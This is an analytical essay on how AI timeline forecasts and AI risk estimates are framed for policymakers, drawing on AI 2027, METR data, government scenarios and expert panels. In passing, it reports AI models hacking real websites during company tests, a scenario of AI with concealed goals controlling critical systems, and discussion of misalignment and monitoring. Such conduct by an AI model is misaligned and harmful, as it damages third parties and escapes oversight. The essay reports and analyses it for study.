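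Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. Grace's respondents put machines that can do every task at 2047 and machines that can do every job at 2116, 69 years later. A job is a set of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Most of the gap is probably an effect of wording. Sarma and colleagues say the later date also depends on economic deployment, which would explain some delay, but respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for jobs also moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, while the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier.

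Two forecasts by the same person can be hard to compare if they are for different milestones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human does. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence is a much harder milestone, so his view changed by more than the two years between the dates. Mowshowitz lists six things a "timeline" can count down to, including a system with given abilities, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

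Some forecasters publish a date for AGI without defining it. The last of nine predictions in the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027". Lee points out that each report includes quite strict grades for its own previous predictions. Of last year's ten, two were graded right, five partly right and three wrong. Without a definition of AGI, there will be nothing to grade the 2027 prediction against.

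One can be too strict about defining AGI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can usefully plan for being inside the cloud while still far below it, even though nobody could say at which step they entered. He adds that the concept becomes less useful as they get closer. A vague definition that did little harm to a forecast of 2060 is a serious problem for a forecast of next year.

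### A scenario's year and its authors' medians

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how AI might go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. By the time it was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, though many people took the title as the date the authors expected.

Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained the choice of year on the day of release in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, but they kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, with roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. The most likely year can fall early in a distribution that has a long tail of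 later dates. In the distribution Ord cites from early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of AGI by then.

The way the team wrote the story may also have made its dates earlier. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending. Suppose a story has three steps, and each takes one year with probability 50 percent, two years with 30 percent and four years with 20 percent. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step gets a story three years long. But the most likely total is four years, the median is six, and the chance of finishing in three is one in eight.

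Eli Lifland and his co-authors say they wanted to be concrete and accepted that this meant showing one of many possible futures. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had found no good scenarios that played events all the way through. That is a good reason to write a scenario, and the same case for scenarios persuaded Bernanke, but it is a weak reason to put the year in the title.

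The confusion got worse in January 2026, after the group published a new model. Newspapers including the Guardian and the Independent reported that a leading expert had delayed his forecast. The AI Futures Project replied that several reports had compared the most likely date in the old forecast with the new model's output at its median settings, which makes any delay look longer. It added that some had wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. By default, the group's website showed a forecast with Lifland's settings, which reporters attributed to Kokotajlo.

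Kokotajlo's median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years. Nine months after the correction, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still said it had moved from 2027 to 2034. The 2034 probably came from that default display. By October, Kokotajlo had spent most of the year moving his dates earlier. Less than six weeks after Voss's article, the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) said that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year. A legislator who saw only those two headlines would think the experts had moved their date seven years earlier in under six weeks.

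The authors are right that these reports contained errors. But when they chose the title, they knew their median dates were later than it implied, and they added the note about modes and medians to the scenario's page only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that worked on the timeline behind the scenario, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. People who knew only the title would not have seen this range of forecasts.

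### The dates by vintage

The AI Futures Project has documented its revisions better than any other source of AI timelines. The table gives the authors' medians. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | | |
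| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | | |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 | | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

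The AGI dates for April 2026 reflect the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported. In November 2026 the group gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028, which puts the median somewhere near the end of 2027.

Kokotajlo's date has therefore slipped by about three and a half years and come back since the start of 2025. Lifland's moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, slipped by four years, and then began moving earlier again. Social Security's depletion date also moved later and then earlier, from 2029 to 2042 to 2034, but over more than 20 years. Some of the slippage in 2025 would have happened anyway, since a median drifts later as time passes without the event, but nine months of waiting can't account for two and a half years.

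The two men share a model and most of their data. Explaining the gap between them, an AI Futures Project author guessed that their biggest difference outside the model's settings was "a pure vibes-level difference" in how close coding agents feel to the goal.

### Evidence, models and definitions

The Social Security Trustees divide each year's change in the program's projected shortfall among six causes and report the effect of each to a hundredth of a percentage point. The AI Futures Project gives reasons for its revisions but rarely says how much each one moved the forecast, so readers have to work out for themselves which revisions came from events in the world.

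Most of Lifland's move from 2031 to 2035 came from changes in modelling, not from signs that AI progress had stalled. He moved his date two years later in July 2025, after corrections to the group's model and some evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. He added two more years in November, based on early results from the replacement model. Kokotajlo's move to later dates owed more to events, as he thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

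The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mixed new evidence with a change of judgement. The group relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that the AI completes about half the time. The new evidence was that recent models had longer horizons than expected. METR had also changed its test, and the group cut its estimate of how long horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo then lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. That last change is a judgement about how capable an Automated Coder must be, and the update doesn't say how much of the shift came from it.

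In August the authors added two more ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff imply, the date is November 2027. If the doubling time is five months but uplift today is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest possible, the date is in the spring of 2030.

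Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that date than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project admits that its authors may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

The August update also changed what the dates mean. Until then, the authors had not settled whether they were forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. They now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which is the closest AI timelines come to a "current law" assumption. This makes the dates clearer, but a legislator who expects regulation to slow AI should expect a later date than the published one. Comparisons with earlier versions are also slightly inexact.

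In a comment on the copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong, one forecaster moved to slightly longer timelines, mostly because they had considered the question more carefully. They added that the numbers weren't very stable.

### The November revision

The latest revision comes closest to being purely a response to evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based distribution had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4 percent. This is a clear sign that the distribution was too narrow, and the Bank of England has rarely had one as clear about its own forecast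 bands.

The estimate is very uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by a total anywhere from 1.3 to 3. One way to get from 2 to 1.7 is to raise 2 to the power 0.8, and doing the same to METR's range gives roughly 1.2 to 2.4. A true value near the bottom of that range would have been much less of a surprise. The forecasters also warned that they had hurried and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these unlikely to change the conclusion. Several simple extrapolations gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the new figure.

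Mowshowitz accepts much of this evidence but rejects the dates. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below, and thinks people are treating a serious possibility as the baseline. He also says many of the people now revising their timelines should have done so months ago, since the companies themselves had been describing the speed-up.

Tadepalli (2026) makes a more fundamental objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to systems that beat experts at everything, because that may need data from fields where it is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on that step, so it should not change their minds about it. This seems right, and it affects how to read the November figures. The forecast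 of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 rests on new evidence, while the 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028 also rests on the group's model of what happens afterwards. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments drove part of the acceleration.

### What the record shows so far

No AGI forecast has come due, so forecasters can so far score only predictions about the steps along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, which they later raised to about 75 percent. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that uplift, which matters most to the scenario, was only 17 percent of what was predicted. One of the scenario's authors answered that company revenue,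 a measure of real use, had since exceeded the prediction.

By November the group estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift had seemed the scenario's weakest prediction in the spring, but a related measure was now its strongest. Progress probably did speed up, but the swing also shows how poorly anyone could measure it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various groups' forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public expected much too little, AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) looks much harsher,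 with four of its five settled predictions marked as missed, including dated claims by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The two accounts are compatible, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd treats it as nearly right. The ledger also collects the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the boldest.

Forecasts with percentiles are easier to learn from. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks a new one reached about 12, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The result was still below her 20th percentile, but the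 year had ten months left. METR's 95 percent interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the outcome is hard to measure precisely, as with British growth figures.

### Broad timelines

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should lead everyone to hold a wide distribution, rather than short or long timelines. Someone with a narrow distribution has to believe that equally informed people are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although that happens about half the time. He also argues that the experts' own distributions are already wide. In early 2026 Kokotajlo, a leading figure in the short-timelines camp, had an 80 percent band from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific progress. His 80 percent band runs from three to a hundred years away.

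Ord thinks a single number does real damage to forecasts like these, because most people would hear "four years" as something like three to five. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still. Under that distribution, a planner who acted only on the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of being wrong. Ord also warns ministers against choosing whichever date they like from inside the range, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until it is too late to do much.

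The first argument depends on forecasters being about equally reliable. Todd's scores suggest that over the past 18 months they were not, and that those with longer timelines made bigger mistakes. That would justify leaning earlier than a plain average of expert views, but not dropping the late tail, because good forecasts of next year's test scores are only indirect evidence about when AI will transform the economy. FutureSearch was more cautious than its co-forecasters about superhuman coders. Their bolder view looked better by the end of 2026, but nobody has tested the forecasts for the later steps.

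Ord wrote before METR's report, and new evidence can justify a narrower distribution. A distribution also narrows because of its shape. An AI Futures Project author has explained that when dates move later, the uncertainty spreads over more years of the tail, and when they move earlier, the forecaster will usually become a little more confident. Kokotajlo's August band for the Automated Coder was about three years wide, while Lifland's was 43 years wide. A policymaker who consulted only Kokotajlo's forecast would have come away with a very different idea of how much anyone knows than one who consulted only Lifland's.

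In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. These methods are less independent than Sarma and colleagues assume when they treat the agreement as a stronger signal. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 because of an argument Lifland was developing, the group's April update gave some weight to what company researchers were saying, and everyone reads the same test results. The review is more convincing on what is missing: resolved forecasts to check calibration against, tests that AI systems do not master within two years, and independent validation of the most influential models. Sarma and colleagues also find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different dates.

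## How are AI risks put to policymakers?

A forecast of when AGI might arrive doesn't show ministers how much harm it might do. Governments learn about the possible harm mostly in three forms: scenarios with no probabilities attached, verbal ratings that AI companies give their own models, and percentages from panels of experts and forecasters.

### Five futures with no odds

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out the British government's current scenarios. It comes from the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence and drew up its first set in 2023. For that first set, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five important and uncertain factors, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Each factor had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team discarded the inconsistent ones, leaving 13,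 and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

For the June 2026 update, the office kept the method, made job losses a sixth factor and rewrote all the scenarios.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little disruption, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Same | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best, and malicious use is widespread |
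| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with humans still supervising most work |
| Transformation Economy | Same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with concealed goals control critical systems |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios assume the same level of AI capability, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so officials can compare the scenarios in each pair to see how much outcomes depend on factors other than capability. Readers of the Bank of England's April scenarios could not separate the effects of one factor from another in this way, because energy prices and wage effects changed together.

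The office tells officials to consider what each future would mean for a policy and adapt the policy until it holds up. They can also use the scenarios to plan for shocks and spot early warnings. The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that officials can add their own, much as Social Security's projections assume current law.

The office put likelihoods outside the scope of the project. It argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, does not go away with more data or probability calculations. Assigning probabilities would also be difficult in practice because the scenarios can overlap or turn into one another, so the probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent. But the three levels of capability barely overlap, and the office could have asked its experts how likely each one was.

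The findings include judgements of likelihood anyway. For example, the office writes that commercial and security pressures drive fast adoption "in most futures". Counting scenarios is a poor way to estimate odds, because the office chose them for variety. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains that the office deliberately left largely favourable futures out of the first set. It added Augmented Growth this year for balance, and that scenario is now the middle one of five. If Goodhart is right that readers treat the middle scenario as the forecast, many officials will expect the economic boom it describes.

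The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its reference scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. Nine questions make 512 combinations. The team dropped those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which 20 outside experts then criticised. (The experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the project is not independent of *AI 2027*.)

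The team decided against assigning likelihoods because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there. But it also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the team left out a future because it seemed improbable or because it seemed less useful.

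Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, acknowledges that an ideal policy would work in every scenario but most work in only some, so someone has to decide which scenarios are more likely. Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies: retraining office workers, which matters most in the Transformation Economy scenario, or protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, which matters most in Open Frontier. The scenarios show that both policies are worth considering, but they don't show which one to fund.

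### "Critical", "low" and "very low"

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate their models in words. OpenAI's best-known ratings describe what a model can do, while Anthropic's describe how much risk remains after safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks associated with a model of "High" capability before deploying it. For a "Critical" model, the company must also minimize the risks sufficiently during development. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Testers can check whether a model meets much of this definition, though "many" is vague. OpenAI gives no figure for how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimized.

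GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls this a level of "cybersecurity capability", but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported it as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Capability is only part of the risk, which also depends on who can use Astra's cyber tools and how well OpenAI's protections work.

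Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In February 2026 it rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as "very low". In April it described the overall risk of a much more capable model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had listed the alignment risk of two newer models as "low" instead of the "very low" in the main text. By August it had raised the rating to "low", explaining that it had become more uncertain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

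None of these statements includes a probability. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a detailed commentary on the August report, explains the reasoning behind the rating. Anthropic divides the risk from misaligned models (those that act on aims a reasonable person would object to) into several types. For each type, the risk is the probability that the misalignment occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

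This is the right structure for a calculation, but Anthropic uses words instead of numbers. For instance, it calls undetected, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally "very unlikely", and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop the resulting harm. If "very unlikely" means between 1 and 10 percent, and safeguards fail 30 to 50 percent of the time, the chance of unstopped harm is between 0.3 and 5 percent. The experiments on "likely" showed that readers do interpret such words this differently.

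By Mowshowitz's account, the argument still supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it trusted the argument less. That reasoning is sound. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the argument is right and the risk is 0.01 percent, and a 5 percent chance that it is flawed and the risk is 2 percent. The overall risk is then about 0.11 percent, 11 times what the argument supports, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Mowshowitz would choose "low" for the same reason even if he accepted Anthropic's main claims, but he doubts several of them, including that Anthropic would notice a seriously misbehaving model. Anthropic learned that its models had hacked real websites during tests only when it reviewed old records.

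METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating in its February report. This is a criticism of the argument, not an estimate of the risk. Because Anthropic gave the rating in words rather than numbers, readers cannot tell how far METR's own estimate would be from it.

### Percentages from panels

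The most ambitious attempt to get better percentages was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and gave superforecasters and specialists in various risks an incentive to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 12 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 and 0.4 percent. The gap did not close even though the participants exchanged millions of words.

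The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

The usual way to settle such a dispute is to compare forecasting records. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but the experts were closer. For example, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across all 38 questions, the two groups scored about the same, and participants' accuracy had no clear connection with how dangerous they thought the future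 was.

The AI questions give some reason to lean towards the experts, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But those questions tested forecasts of what AI could do, and nobody in the tournament has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

Experts also disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts thought it at least 81 percent likely that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30 percent or less. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came in November 2026.

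The LEAP panel asked separately about slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in May and June 2026 gave these probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years:

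| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is about 12 times as high with rapid progress. Separate estimates for each scenario show how much the risk depends on the speed of AI progress, and policymakers can apply their own odds to each scenario. Someone who thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only ones possible would put the risk by 2100 at about 6 percent.

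The definition of a catastrophe matters even more than the speed of progress. When LEAP asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. The two groups' estimates were close, perhaps because this smaller event resembles accidents and cyberattacks that have already happened.

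A second new panel produced much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations took no new measures. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate fell to 12 percent with "pragmatic" safety measures.

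"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so a minister should not read 21.5 percent as the chance of a million deaths. Even so, the figures look high beside LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave their smaller event, if it happened at all, a 25 percent chance of happening by 2031, which implies a probability of about 16 percent by then (0.62 × 0.25). That covers AI-driven events of every kind, yet the Delphi panel gave several single risks a higher probability each. The gap probably comes partly from harms to society that only the Delphi panel counted, and partly from Saeri and colleagues' use of means, which a few very worried experts can pull up.

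Readers cannot simply combine the 18 risks into one overall probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but if they tended to occur together, it could be as low as 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a high overall probability, since they did not ask experts to estimate one. They also describe their numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

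Advocates on either side can quote a correct figure that suits them from Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, because the median and mean are far apart. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The question set no deadline, so an official cannot tell whether 5 percent refers to this century or to all of time. When researchers put a similar question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the mean was 50.5 percent, though this mainly shows that people who attend such events are not typical.

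### The International AI Safety Report

Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which combines scenarios with forecasts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) supplied four scenarios, in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each is paired with a historical comparison. For stalling, it is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly until about 1960 and then levelled off. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but do not estimate their probabilities.

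Bengio and colleagues do report probabilities for one form of acceleration, in which six years' worth of progress happens in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20 percent, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. The report prints both figures without averaging them, so a policymaker can see how much the groups disagree. But it does not link these forecasts to the scenarios, so the scenario in which progress accelerates has the same label, "plausible", as the one in which it stalls.

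The label "plausible" also does not show when it has stopped being true. In the stalled scenario of the February 2026 report, progress reaches fundamental limits soon after 2025. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress pointed the other way, so a probability for that scenario would have had to fall during the year.

### How insurers and emergency planners state rare losses

Flood and storm planners often describe a rare loss by its return period, the average time between events at least that severe. A 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, and about a 26 percent chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). The term leads some people to think that a 100-year flood last year makes them safe for the next 99.

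European Union law applies the same idea to insurers, which must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of possible outcomes over the coming year, known as a 1-in-200-year standard. Under the standard formula, the insurer works out the 1-in-200 loss for each type of risk and combines the losses using correlations that regulators have published. If two risks each have a 1-in-200 loss of €100 million and their correlation is 0.25, the requirement is √(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100), or about €158 million, not €200 million. Readers of the Social Security Trustees' scenarios have to guess both the percentile of each assumption and the correlation between assumptions.

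The next table restates some of the AI figures as yearly chances. It assumes the chance is the same every year, which few forecasters believe.

| Estimate | Event | Stated probability | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU capital standard | Losses exceed an insurer's capital | 0.5% in one year | 1 in 200 |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar | 21.5% in five years | 1 in 21 |
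| LEAP experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 | 1 in 26 |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 1% by 2030 | 1 in 450 |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% by 2030 | 1 in 5,600 |

The common scale makes the AI estimates look more comparable with the insurers' standard than they are. Insurers estimate a 1-in-200 storm loss from decades of claims and weather data, using a model to cover storms worse than any on record. No such data exist for an AI catastrophe, and the fact that none has happened so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. After *n* years without an event, the record can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only yearly probabilities above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). ChatGPT has been available for four years, which gives a limit of 53 percent a year. Showing from experience alone that the yearly risk is below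 1 in 200, at the same confidence, would take about 600 years without a catastrophe.

Return periods also work only if the danger stays much the same from year to year, or changes slowly enough to model, whereas AI systems change within months. Capital helps only with losses that someone survives to pay for, so an insurer's standard is no use for the extinction estimates.

The UK's National Risk Register relies less on past losses. For each danger, such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst version that is still plausible enough to plan for. The 2023 edition scored each scenario for impact and gave it a likelihood band, from under 0.2 percent to over 25 percent. Without the band, people mistake the worst case for a forecast. In 2009 the government's reasonable worst case for swine flu was 65,000 deaths in the UK, but fewer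 than 500 people died.

A reasonable worst case suits AI better than a return period does, because planners can write one for something that has never happened. But they still have to agree on what is reasonable, and people dispute that for the largest AI risks. If the risk is spread evenly to 2100, the concerned group's 20 percent comes to about 1.4 percent over five years, which would fall in the middle of the register's five bands. The sceptics' 0.12 percent comes to less than 0.01 percent, so remote that planners might leave it out. The 2023 register listed AI among the "chronic" risks, which build up over time, and did not score it.

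Cybercrime is the nearest thing AI risk has to a record of past losses. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone can check these forecasts against the FBI's yearly totals, but those totals cover all cyber-enabled crime, so they do not show how much of the loss AI caused.

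## Which formats suit AI timelines and AI risks?

AI forecasters could use any of the actuaries' and central banks' formats, but each depends on something that AI forecasting may lack. A fan chart whose width is based on past errors needs a record of those errors. A simulation needs a model that people trust. Scenarios need stated likelihoods, or readers will supply their own.

### What AI forecasting has to work with

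AI forecasters have a record of past errors only for short-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. The table shows the four tests that were scored as percentages.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
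| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |

The typical error, calculated as the Federal Reserve does, is about 12 points. A forecaster could put a band of 12 points either side of a forecast of next year's scores and expect it to contain the result about 70 percent of the time. This fan would be based on real errors, but it would be weak because it would rest on four errors from a single year. It would also be a poor guide to other kinds of forecast. The same forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. There are no errors to use for the date of AGI, since no forecast has come due.

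AI forecasters have simulations, but few people outside the teams that built them have reason to trust the results. The Social Security Trustees and CBO run separate models of the same programme, so each is a check on the other. Sarma and colleagues find few independent models of AI timelines and few people building them. Outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. Estimates of some inputs, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, differ by orders of magnitude. These models are useful for showing what follows from stated inputs, but their percentiles deserve less weight than the Trustees'.

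Likelihoods for scenarios are easier to get, because a panel can state them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked each respondent how likely each was. The average economist gave a 61 percent chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios combined. Economists expected the US economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year in the rapid scenario, compared with 2.5 percent when they weighed everything together. This gives a minister the odds of each scenario along with its consequences, which the British government's scenarios do not provide.

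Poorly chosen scenarios make the odds less useful. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post about the LEAP panel's use of similar scenarios, argues that even the slow one is close to AGI, so people who expect slower progress have no scenario to assign their probability to. LEAP also asked what share of panellists would pick each scenario in 2030, which is not quite the same as asking how likely each scenario is. Progress in 2026 has made the slow scenario look less extreme, at least for software, and a publisher can easily add a category for "slower than any of these".

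### A worked date forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will reach a milestone when some measure of its capability is 100 times today's level. That takes about 6.6 doublings (2^6.64 ≈ 100). The milestone arrives after about 20 months if the measure doubles every three months, 27 months if it doubles every four, and 46 months if it doubles every seven.

The inputs here are illustrative, although the doubling times resemble published rates for METR's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR once suggested a range for the period since 2024 with three months at the fast end, based on only six data points. The probabilities in the next table are invented,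 and the forecast starts in January 2027.

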